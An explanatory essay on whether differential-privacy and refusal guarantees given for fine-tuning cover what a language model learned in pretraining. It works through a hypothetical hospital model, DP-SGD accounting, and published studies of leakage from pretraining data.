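# Whether safety and privacy guarantees made in fine-tuning extend to the pretrained model

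## The two stages of training and the parts of a guarantee

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next token. Developers usually set these weights in two stages. In pretraining, they train the network on a very large general corpus, mostly web pages. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller dataset to adapt the model to a task or teach it to refuse harmful requests.

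Many assurances that developers give about a model concern only fine-tuning. A bank may promise that its chatbot reveals almost nothing about any one customer whose records were used in fine-tuning. A developer may report that its model refuses nearly all of a list of dangerous requests. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the finished model also retains what it learned in pretraining. Whether an assurance covers that depends on exactly what the developer promised.

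### What each stage does to the weights

*RLP* (2025) describes the standard pretraining task as next-token prediction, which means predicting the next word from the text so far. The data needs no labeling because each document already contains the answers. The training program compares the network's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode grammar, many facts and several programming languages. The pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, is called the base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since many web pages are lists of questions.

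The Olmo 3 models are a convenient case because the Allen Institute for AI, unlike most developers, shares its pretraining corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering and removing duplicates reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. The final mix, from all sources, has 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76% of the tokens, academic PDFs about 14% and computer code about 7%.

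Fine-tuning then updates the same weights further, using one or more of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write example answers to prompts, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. The score can come from a second network trained on human comparisons, or from a simple rule that checks the output against a reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives these as the two main varieties, "from human feedback" and "with verifiable rewards".

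Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning, went through all three kinds of fine-tuning. For the smaller of its two sizes, Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.27 million supervised examples, then 200,000 preference pairs, then roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. About 90,000 of the supervised examples, or 4%, deal with safety.

Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) reports that Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining and 45 billion for all training after the base model, a ratio of about 130 to one. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the paper reports 8 trillion tokens for pretraining, another 3.2 trillion for intermediate training, and 37.5 billion for the rest.

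That intermediate training, which developers call midtraining, makes pretraining and fine-tuning slightly harder to separate. After the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens of selected material, which deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. They count this as part of building the base model, and it makes sense to follow them, but a "base model" may therefore have already been trained on text that looks a lot like fine-tuning data.

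Fine-tuning need not move every weight. The best-known shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small add-on. A network stores most of its weights in large matrices. For each chosen matrix W, with a rows and b columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + LR

Here L has a rows and r columns, R has r rows and b columns, and r is a small number such as 4 or 16. Only L and R change during training. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 16, L and R together have about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, stress that the starting values must make the model with its add-on behave exactly like the base model before the first training step. Everything that fine-tuning contributes is then in L and R, so deleting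 them restores the base model bit for bit.

### Closed and open weights

A developer also decides who gets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company can keep them private, give some users limited access, or let anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight. With a closed model, users send prompts to the provider's servers and get text back. The provider can keep updating its safety filters, watch for misuse, revoke access, or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. Some providers offer an intermediate arrangement, a fine-tuning service where customers upload training data but never see the weights.

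Once people have downloaded the weights, those controls are gone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the developer cannot monitor what users do with the model, and that users can fine-tune its safeguards away. The developer also cannot recall the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a correction works only where downstream developers adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can roll it out to everyone.

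Open weights also let organisations fine-tune a model without sharing their sensitive data. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes healthcare and finance organisations whose rules forbid sending raw records to an outside company. They cannot use a provider's fine-tuning service, so they download an open model and train it on their own machines.

### A hospital's model

Suppose a hospital downloads a model that someone else pretrained on web text, and wants it to draft letters and summaries in the style of its own doctors. The hospital fine-tunes the model on 10,000 patient notes with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training. The number ε measures how tight the limit is, with smaller values being stronger, and the hospital chooses ε = 1. It follows the method that Yu and colleagues propose, public pretraining followed by private fine-tuning.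 The base weights stay unchanged, and the privacy protection applies to the training of an add-on to the model.

The hospital then adds 2,000 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. That is a realistic number. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of them refusals. They reviewed the replies by hand, mixed 100 to 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned with LoRA.

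If each note is about 500 tokens long, the notes total roughly 5 million tokens, about a millionth of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. The hospital now tells its patients and its board that the model is private and safe.

### Four parts of a guarantee

NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. A buyer can't judge this guarantee without knowing more, even though it sounds absolute. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a NIST draft since replaced by a final version, breaks such a promise into components, including its numerical parameters, the unit it protects and the adversary it assumes. The same approach works for promises about refusals if duration is added to the components. A complete guarantee states what it protects, what quantity it bounds,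 what access it assumes an adversary has, and how long it lasts.

Even when a guarantee is mathematical, it is easy to mistake what it protects. "One record" could mean one note or one patient, and a patient with forty notes gets much weaker protection if the hospital counted by note. Researchers use different units. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) protects a stretch of 512 tokens in one experiment and a whole document in another, and reports that VaultGemma, a model pretrained with differential privacy, protects stretches of 1,024 tokens. Whatever unit the hospital chooses, it is a unit of the fine-tuning data, so the guarantee does not cover the details of a new patient that a doctor types into the finished model, as *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) points out. For a guarantee about refusals, the hospital would have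 to name the kinds of request it means, because "harmful requests" is too vague.

ε is a bound proved about the training procedure, and it covers every possible outcome of training, including ones that nobody tested. A full statement of the guarantee also needs a second number, δ, which practitioners usually set well below one divided by the number of people in the data, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). A refusal rate is measured on a set of test requests. If the model refuses 98 of 100, the hospital knows how it responded to those 100 and can make a reasonable guess about similar ones. Most protections for AI models are also empirical. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) that developers adopt them because they appear to work in practice, and that new attacks may break them.

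Vassilev and colleagues also supply the usual terms for an attacker's access. A black-box attacker can send queries and see replies but has little or no other information about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data and the design of the model. Grey-box attackers fall in between, such as someone who has the weights but not the training data. The hospital's privacy limit holds regardless of what else the adversary knows or how much computing power they have, as *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) explains, and it holds against someone who has the weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) counts this as a drawback, because it burdens a service that exposes only its outputs with protection against an attacker it will never face. The refusal rate, by contrast, describes how the model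 responds when somebody types a request. If the hospital gives the weights to a partner clinic, the privacy limit on the notes still holds, but people there can retrain the model, which could weaken its refusals.

The hospital's two promises differ most in how long they last, which is the part of a guarantee that gets the least attention. Differential privacy has a property called post-processing, which means that no later computation can weaken the limit unless it uses the protected data again. After training on the notes, the hospital can therefore train on its 2,000 refusals without weakening the privacy guarantee, provided that nobody drew on the notes to write those examples. Training on the same notes again does weaken it. Two separate training runs at ε = 1 add up, by the simplest accounting, to ε = 2. The guarantee also gives no protection if someone steals the raw notes from the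 hospital's server, as Near and Darais warn. Refusals have no matching theorem, so any later change to the weights could affect them, even one unrelated to safety.

### Claims about data, behaviour and capability

The phrase "private and safe" combines three kinds of claim. A claim about data concerns what the model stores or reveals about particular records in its training set. A claim about behaviour concerns what the model does when people use it. A claim about capability concerns what the model can do given some input or after a little further training, whether or not it does so by default.

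A model can meet a guarantee about its outputs without meeting one about its weights, and vice versa. It can hold a patient's address in its weights and reliably decline to print it. It can also have strict differential privacy for every note and comply with any harmful request it gets. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a related distinction for unlearning, which is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Removing information from the weights does not guarantee what the model will output, because models generalise beyond the exact contents of their training data. Suppressing an output can also leave the information in the weights.

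The data a guarantee covers may not include everything the model has seen about a person. Suppose a patient kept a public blog about her illness, and a web crawler copied it years before the hospital downloaded the model. The ε = 1 limit covers her clinical notes but not her blog, which was never in the fine-tuning data. Filters at the pretraining stage might not have caught the blog either. When Ettinger and colleagues removed personal information from their academic PDFs, they asked whether a type of document was meant for the public, so they removed bank statements but kept conference papers that listed their authors' employers. A blog would pass that test. Yu and colleagues concede in a footnote that public pretraining data can raise privacy concerns, but reply that the privacy loss has already happened because the pretrained models have already been released. That is a fair account of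 how much privacy loss the hospital added. But if the model prints the patient's diagnosis, she has no easy way of telling whether it came from her blog or her notes, and the hospital's guarantee covers only the notes.

A year later, the hospital fine-tunes the model again on transcripts of appointment bookings, which contain nothing harmful and no refusals. The limit on the original notes still holds, because the new fine-tuning counts as post-processing. The behaviour claim may no longer hold, because the reported refusal rate describes last year's weights. Someone has to measure it again before anyone can rely on it.

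The hospital never quite claimed that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, though a board member who hears "safe" may well assume it. A pretraining mix like that of Olmo 3 includes some 84 million academic documents. The hospital wrote refusals for the requests its staff could think of and tested the model on similar ones. Nobody checked whether it could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen or break into another hospital's network. Differential privacy doesn't address this risk, because it limits what the patient notes contributed, and the relevant chemistry or code was already in the weights before the model was trained on them. If anything, the refusals make such knowledge harder to detect, because a model that refuses to answer scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge.

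## What differential privacy in fine-tuning promises, and to whom

Of the hospital's two promises, privacy is the one with an exact definition. The definition applies to a randomised procedure, meaning one whose result depends partly on chance. Here the procedure is fine-tuning, the input is the set of patient notes, and the result is the finished weights. Two sets of notes are neighbours if they are identical except that one has a single extra record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every pair of neighbours D and D′, and every set S of possible results, satisfy

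Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. S could be, for example, the set containing every setting of the weights that would make the model complete a certain patient's name with her diagnosis. If training without her note would rarely produce such a model, then training with her note must also rarely produce one. The limit also holds when D and D′ are swapped.

The guarantee requires training to be randomized. Otherwise, someone who already knew the other 9,999 notes could train the model with and without the last one and see which run reproduced the published weights.

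### What ε = 1 and ε = 8 allow

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital used a certain note. Leaving δ aside, examining the finished model can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, even odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of about 73%. At ε = 8, the factor is 2,981, so the probability can rise to nearly 100%.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can change | A 50% suspicion can rise to | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
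|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less. But the guarantee rules out only outcomes worse than these, which at ε = 8 means it rules out very little for anyone who already has a reasonable suspicion.

In *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) describe an equivalent definition, which limits how well any test can tell the two datasets apart. If an attacker accepts wrongly flagging 5% of the notes the hospital did not use, then at ε = 1 no test can correctly flag more than 13.6% of the notes it did use. At ε = 8 the limit rises to 99.97%, and it only starts to matter if the attacker is very cautious. An attacker who accepts wrongly flagging one unused note in 10,000 can correctly flag at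 most 30% of the used ones.

The second number, δ, allows for results that break the e^ε limit. It has to be small because, as Sarwate and colleagues point out, a procedure that published one randomly chosen note in full would satisfy the definition with δ equal to one divided by the number of notes, or 1 in 10,000 for the hospital. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a worst case in which an attacker identifies each record with probability δ. The expected number of exposed records is then δ times the size of the dataset, which is 0.1 for 10,000 notes and δ = 10⁻⁵. The paper adds that the usual noise-based methods do not fail in this catastrophic way. When those methods exceed ε, a somewhat larger ε still holds.

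### One step of DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In ordinary SGD, the program takes a small random group of examples and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per trainable weight, giving the direction in which the error on that example rises fastest. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights a little in the direction opposite to the average. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and change the weights in a recognisable way.

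Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, add two operations, clipping and noise. Suppose the hospital draws about 100 of its 10,000 notes for one step. The program first computes a separate gradient g for each note. It then clips each gradient to a maximum length C:

clipped g = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

With C = 1, the program leaves a routine note's gradient of length 0.3 unchanged. A note about a very rare disease might have a gradient of length 5, which the program shrinks to length 1 without changing its direction. It then sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. It divides the result by 100 and updates the weights as usual.

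A single note can shift the sum by at most 1, while the noise in that direction is typically around 4 when σ = 4, so nobody who sees the result can be confident that the note was there. But if all 100 notes push the weights the same way, say towards the doctors' usual abbreviations, their contributions can add up to as much as 100 and stand out clearly from the noise. The model can therefore learn the style of the notes without learning much about any one of them.

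Each step leaks a little information, and the leakage adds up over training, which is called composition. Over thousands of steps, adding the ε values and the δ values gives a uselessly large total, so Abadi and colleagues devised a tighter method of accounting. It uses the exact distribution of the noise and each note's 1% chance of entering any given step. For 10,000 steps with σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their method gives ε of about 1.26. The best earlier general theorem gave 9.34 for the same training, so the improvement came entirely from the proof. Since ε grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, the hospital could reach ε = 1 by stopping after about 6,300 steps.

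The calculation assumes that the program picks each note independently at every step. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that people usually shuffle the data and split it into groups instead, which is faster but not quite the procedure the proof covers.

### How private fine-tuning became practical

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains, so the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trainable weights. The LoRA add-on from the earlier example had about 131,000 entries for a matrix of 16.8 million, so training only the add-on cuts that length by a factor of about 11. For years researchers expected this growth to make DP-SGD work badly on large language models.

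Starting from a pretrained model changed that. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) was an early attempt. The authors trained a base model on public text without privacy, then fine-tuned it with DP-SGD. They carefully described the result as "differentially private with respect to our tuning dataset".

Two papers that first appeared in 2021 brought the accuracy of private fine-tuning close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues used the add-on method that the hospital follows. They trained less than 1% of the weights of RoBERTa-Large, and at ε = 6.7 their private version scored 87.8% on MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.2% without privacy. Across four language tasks it averaged 90.3%, while the best earlier private method averaged 83.9% with a weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 8).

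Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, got good results at ε = 3 and ε = 8 largely by changing the training settings. They found that private training works better with larger batches of examples and larger steps than people normally use in fine-tuning, because a large batch dilutes the noise added for privacy. They also made the tasks more like pretraining. To classify reviews as positive or negative, they had the model fill in a missing word, which improved accuracy by 3% to 5%.

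The two papers agree that larger pretrained models gave better private results, contrary to what the square-root argument had led people to expect, but they disagree about why. Yu and colleagues argue that training few weights helps because the noise then leaves most of the pretrained knowledge intact. Li and colleagues found that methods with fewer trainable weights did not necessarily beat training all of them.

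The method is still in use, often with a larger ε than the hospital's. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* describes LoRA fine-tuning of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles at ε = 8 and ε = 16. The researchers had the models write articles about AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was pretrained, and checked the claims. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. The figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, slightly below the 32.9% of the base model, which was not trained on the articles. At ε = 8, the noise seems to have hidden most of the new facts along with the individual records. A hospital that fine-tunes at ε = 1 should expect less accurate summaries than it would get without differential privacy.

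### The theorem for two-stage training

The hospital's guarantee concerns fine-tuning that starts from somebody else's model. Write A(w, F) for the weights that result when DP-SGD starts from model w and trains on fine-tuning records F. The theorem is that for every fixed starting model w, every pair of neighbouring fine-tuning datasets F and F′, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(w, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(w, F′) ∈ S] + δ

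The reason is that the starting model can affect the direction and length of a note's gradient, but clipping happens afterwards. Whatever w is, no note can contribute more than C, and the noise has the same size. In their accounting, Abadi and colleagues treat the results of earlier steps as an extra input to the next step and take the worst case over every possible value of that input. Starting weights can enter the proof in the same way.

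Theoretical work on learning from a mixture of public and private data uses the same form of guarantee. *Private Distribution Learning with Public Data* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2023) requires privacy only for the private samples. In *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data* (2019), the public dataset likewise "entails no privacy constraint".

The same w appears on both sides of the inequality. The theorem compares the hospital's training with and without a certain note, starting from the same base model in both cases. No pretraining record is added or removed. If the "fine-tuning" ignored the notes and returned the base model unchanged, it would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, which is perfect privacy for the notes, but the resulting model would still reveal everything that the base model revealed.

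The guarantee also requires w to be fixed, meaning that the choice of w must not depend on the notes. If the hospital fine-tunes five base models and keeps whichever does best on the notes, that choice also leaks some information about the notes. Ponomareva and colleagues stress that the privacy calculation has to include such tuning, and that many academic papers leave it out.

### Anna, Ben and Clara

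Three people show what the theorem does and does not cover. Anna is a patient with one note in the fine-tuning data and nothing about her on the web. Ben has never been to the hospital, but a forum page with his name and address is in the pretraining corpus. Clara is the patient whose blog is in the pretraining corpus and whose note is in the fine-tuning data.

Let P be the pretraining corpus and B the pretraining procedure, so the base model is B(P) and the finished model is A(B(P), F). Let ε₁ be whatever limit someone has proved for pretraining, and ε₂ = 1 the hospital's limit.

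Removing Anna's note changes F but not P. This is the comparison in the theorem, so ε₂ = 1 applies to her in full. If 0.1% of training runs without her note would produce a model that gives her diagnosis, then at most 0.27% plus δ of runs with her note will.

Removing Ben's page changes P and leaves F alone. Fine-tuning doesn't use P again, so it can't expose more about Ben than the base model already did, and his limit is ε₁. Ordinary pretraining has no proved limit, so Ben has no guarantee, even if the hospital lowers ε₂ to 0.001. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) write in *Position* that data in the pretraining set gets "absolutely no privacy", which is why they object to calling such a model private.

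Removing Clara changes both datasets, to P′ and F′. The probability of ending in S is a sum over every base model w that pretraining might produce. With both δs set to zero, each of the two factors in the sum has its own limit:

Pr[A(B(P), F) ∈ S] = Σ Pr[B(P) = w] × Pr[A(w, F) ∈ S]

≤ Σ e^ε₁ × Pr[B(P′) = w] × e^ε₂ × Pr[A(w, F′) ∈ S]

= e^(ε₁ + ε₂) × Pr[A(B(P′), F′) ∈ S]

So Clara's total limit is ε₁ + ε₂. If the hospital had started from a model pretrained with differential privacy at ε₁ = 2, and her blog had counted as one record, the total would be 3 and a 50% suspicion could rise to 95%. With ordinary pretraining, ε₁ has no finite value, so neither does the sum, and there is no proven limit on what the model could reveal about Clara. It may still reveal nothing about her.

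Clara keeps one useful guarantee. Given the base model, and leaving δ aside, her note can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of 2.72. But her blog may already have raised the probability to which that factor applies. Suppose that, because of the blog, 30% of fine-tuning runs without her note would produce a model that reveals her diagnosis. With her note, that share could rise to about 74%, because the share of runs that don't, 70%, can shrink by a factor of at most 2.72. Under the same ε, Anna's risk stays below a third of a percent.

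Researchers also choose fine-tuning data to avoid overlap with the pretraining data. For its GPT-J experiments, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* used articles written after GPT-J's pretraining data ended, on the grounds that overlap would invalidate the guarantee. Strictly, the theorem would still hold with overlap, but it would no longer limit what the finished model reveals about text that appeared in both datasets.

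The GPT-J experiments suggest that the noise in private fine-tuning does not blur what the base model memorized about Ben. They tested the models on 250 Wikipedia articles that were in the pretraining data but not in the fine-tuning data, and found no significant difference between private and ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is indirect, because these were encyclopedia facts and not somebody's home address, but it fits the mathematics, which requires the noise to hide only what the fine-tuning records contributed.

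### One note or one patient

Anna had one note, but many patients have more, so it matters whether the hospital applies differential privacy to each note or to each patient. The number of records per person can vary widely. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, the median sender had two messages in the training set and one sender had 5,049.

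If the hospital protects single notes with a limit of ε, a rule called group privacy gives a patient with k notes a limit of kε. δ grows even faster. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with 20 records per person and ε = 2 for each record. The limit per person is ε = 40, and a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per person requires a δ of 10⁻²⁴ per record. For a hospital patient with 40 notes, each with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the rule gives ε = 40 and a δ far above 1. Because no probability exceeds 1, any procedure satisfies the inequality with such a δ, so the rule establishes no protection for this patient. There are tighter calculations for DP-SGD, but a hospital that protects single notes still can't simply tell its sickest patients, who tend to have the most notes, that they have ε = 1.

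It can fix this by capping the number of notes per patient and adding enough noise to cover all of one patient's notes. Or it can change the training step so that the program draws patients instead of notes, averages the gradients of each patient's notes, and clips that average. A patient with 40 notes then has no more influence than Anna. Chua and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2, a small older model, and both reduced accuracy. With the cap set at ten randomly chosen emails per sender, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 19.5 without privacy, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On a set of book summaries, where they protected whole books, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 without privacy to 27.3 at ε = 1.

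Protecting all of a patient's records as one unit still leaves out other people mentioned in them. Anna's note may mention that her brother drinks, and if his wife is also a patient, information about him is spread across both women's records. Ponomareva and colleagues concede that the right unit to protect in text is hard to find for this kind of reason.

"Neighbour" can be defined differently in two reports of the same ε. Some researchers add or remove a record, as above, and others replace one record with another. Ponomareva and colleagues note that at the same ε, the replacement definition gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong.

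### Later training and hostile base models

Under the post-processing property, later training can't weaken the limit on the notes. Suppose someone applies a computation f, which doesn't use the notes, to the finished weights. The result is in a set S exactly when the finished weights are in T, the set of all weights that f maps into S. The definition covers every set of weights, including T, so the same ε and δ hold for the result. This applies to the refusal training, to compressing the model to fit a smaller computer, and to any number of questions from users. It also applies to an attacker who downloads the original base model and compares it with the hospital's version weight by weight.

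The property protects only the notes. The booking transcripts from the following year are new data, and they have no guarantee if the hospital trains on them without differential privacy. If Anna made any of those bookings, she is then in much the same position as Clara. Her note keeps its limit of ε = 1, but there is no finite limit on what the model reveals about her from the note and the transcripts together. This is true whichever training stage comes first.

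The theorem holds for every base model w, including one that somebody built to steal the notes. The limit on Anna's note stands even if that person also controls all the other records. The guarantee does require the hospital to do the clipping and add the noise itself, using software it trusts. The hospital must also keep the notes from affecting the model by another route, such as a tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) built from them.

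A corrupted base model can still make a weak guarantee much more dangerous in practice. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that such a model can bring the measured leakage close to the proved limit. Many practitioners accept ε = 8 or more because they presume that real attacks will fall far short of that limit. A hospital that can't confirm its base model is trustworthy should therefore choose ε as if the worst case in the table will happen.

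## Whether a model fine-tuned privately on web pretraining can be called private

The theorem for two-stage training limits the privacy loss for Anna's note but not for Ben's forum page. The hospital could still call its model private, since it did everything the definition requires for the notes. Tramèr and colleagues argue that it shouldn't, because text on the open web can be sensitive, models memorise some of it, and private fine-tuning does nothing to protect it. If they are right, a model sold as "privacy-preserving" can print someone's home address without breaking its guarantee. They conclude that the label misleads people.

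### Sensitive text on the open web

Their main example is an imaginary company that fine-tunes GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on its users' chat messages. The company uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹², which are much stricter than the hospital's settings. A user called Peter W. types the beginning of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly and adds his fax number, physical address and email address. The company tells him that its guarantee still holds, because years earlier he had posted the number with some technical documents in a report to the government. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 can in fact produce his number.

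Peter at least chose to publish his details, although for a different purpose, but other people never made that choice. GPT-2's training data included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political topics, and the people who wrote them probably didn't know that anyone was recording. Tramèr and colleagues also cite a report that a programmer accidentally uploaded a cryptocurrency wallet's private key to GitHub. The coding assistant Copilot memorised the key, and another user withdrew the money.

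One reply is that publication caused the harm and training added nothing to it. Yu and colleagues made a similar argument, that the privacy loss from pretrained models has already happened. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a model spreads the information much further than the original page did. They compare this to doxing, where someone collects scattered personal details and posts them in one place. They describe their argument as a subjective moral one and leave the legal question aside.

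How convincing the argument is depends on the case. A phone number that any search engine returns is hardly more exposed because a model has also memorised it. The wallet key is a stronger example, since its owner didn't know it was public and the model output it to a stranger. A few cases like this are enough, because the argument doesn't depend on all web text being sensitive. They also show that models memorise some personal details, but not how often they do so.

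### Detecting pretraining data through a fine-tuned model

The lack of a guarantee for pretraining data doesn't prove that any of it leaks. Fine-tuning changes the model, and the changes might hide traces of that data.

*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker can query the fine-tuned model but has no access to the base model. The attacker also knows the model's design and how the developer trained it, and can draw samples from the same sources as the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets.

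Most of their experiments used image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train many times. They pretrained 129 models, each on a random half of the same image collection, and then fine-tuned them for a new task. They attacked one model at a time and used the other 128 to learn how pretraining on a particular picture affects a model's outputs. About 64 of the 128 had the picture in their pretraining data. Querying each model with several flipped or cropped copies of the picture gave 1,024 sets of outputs, enough to train a small classifier to tell whether a model was pretrained on it.

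A picture seen in pretraining can affect a fine-tuned model's predictions even if that model has no label for it. In one case, a model that had seen a photo of a dugong in pretraining was more confident after fine-tuning that the photo showed an elephant or a platypus, while its confidence in "scissors" hardly changed.

Abascal and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the model was fine-tuned to sort similar pictures into broader categories, their attack reached 0.78. An attacker who could query the base model directly got 0.83, so fine-tuning did very little to hide membership. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack correctly flagged 16.1% of members.

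They report that the leakage persists when the fine-tuning is differentially private. The reason is clear in the experiments where they froze the pretrained weights and trained only a new final layer. Private training there adds noise only to the final layer and leaves the pretraining pictures' effects on the other layers unchanged.

They also worked out a simplified case that shows when to expect more leakage. Suppose someone estimates the average of a small dataset Y with help from a large related dataset X:

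estimate = α × (average of X) + (1 − α) × (average of Y)

When the two datasets are more alike, the best α is larger and the published estimate reveals more about X. In one calculation, the best α is 0.77 and a membership inference attack on X has an AUC of 0.96. Doubling the distance between the datasets lowers these figures to 0.51 and 0.78. Fine-tuning on data that resembles the pretraining data should likewise preserve more of the base model, including its traces of individual records.

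The image results may not apply to Ben. His forum page is one of billions of documents, so it probably leaves a much fainter trace than one picture in a small collection. Abascal and colleagues did attack fine-tuned language models, but they lacked the resources to pretrain their own, so they couldn't compare models pretrained with and without a given text. Their experiments show that private fine-tuning can leave pretraining data detectable, but not how often this happens in a large language model. The GPT-J experiments are more relevant to that question, since private fine-tuning there left the base model's knowledge of Wikipedia about as intact as ordinary fine-tuning did.

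### Replies to the argument

One answer to Tramèr and colleagues is that the formal claim is correct, since researchers who limit it to their fine-tuning data have said exactly what they protect. Tramèr and colleagues agree that the claim is "rigorous and precise", but they object to how other people will understand it. If Ben asks why a private model printed his address, the hospital can only tell him that his page was not part of the data it chose to protect. Tramèr and colleagues worry that people in his position will stop trusting differential privacy altogether, including in the US census, where it covers everyone's data.

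Better public education might help, but they doubt it. People already find a privacy guarantee hard to understand when it covers a single dataset, and adding a second, unprotected dataset makes it harder. People often can't know which of their data is public.

The appeal to precision works for a research paper that states the qualification, but not for a hospital leaflet that just says "private". The hospital could make its claim honest by adding a sentence saying that the limit covers patient notes and that the base model has no such limit. Ben's address would still be as exposed as before.

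To protect Ben, developers would have to change the pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues suggest using carefully curated sources such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners have agreed to this use. Either would remove the assumption that the pretraining data is sensitive. But much of the benefit of pretraining seems to come from huge collections that nobody has curated, and even ImageNet, a standard and closely studied collection of labelled photos, contains images of nudity and images of children. Consent is also hard to get, because someone who agrees to share data "to help improve this product" may expect the developer to see it, but not every other user. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether curated data alone could give similar benefits.

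The main practical reply to their argument is that those benefits are large. On the usual ImageNet test, in which a model sorts photos into 1,000 categories, a method without any pretraining reached 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8. The best model trained on the same photos without privacy reached at least 86.7%. With pretraining on 4 billion web images, researchers reached 86.8% at ε = 1, which gives the ImageNet photos a much stricter guarantee than ε = 8. This explains why developers like the method, but the people in the 4 billion web images still have no protection.

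Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that results from such tests carry over to hospitals. Researchers often pretrain on ImageNet and then fine-tune "privately" on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories that ImageNet also covers. CLIP, an OpenAI model, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without training on any of its photos, and so with perfect privacy for them. Two of the ImageNet studies treated ImageNet as the "private" data, though any researcher can get its photos, and used a Google collection that outsiders can't download as the "public" data.

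Medical data may be very different from web data. BASIC-L, another model pretrained on web images, scored 59.6% on a medical test, barely better than guessing. In a later study, however, pretrained models that were privately fine-tuned on chest X-rays came close to the best non-private results. The study did not include private training from scratch for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the pretraining helped.

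Finally, Tramèr and colleagues worry that the best pretrained models are too large to run on people's own devices, so users have to send their text to a remote company. The hospital avoids this by running the model itself. Tramèr and colleagues also note that small models have improved since they first wrote.
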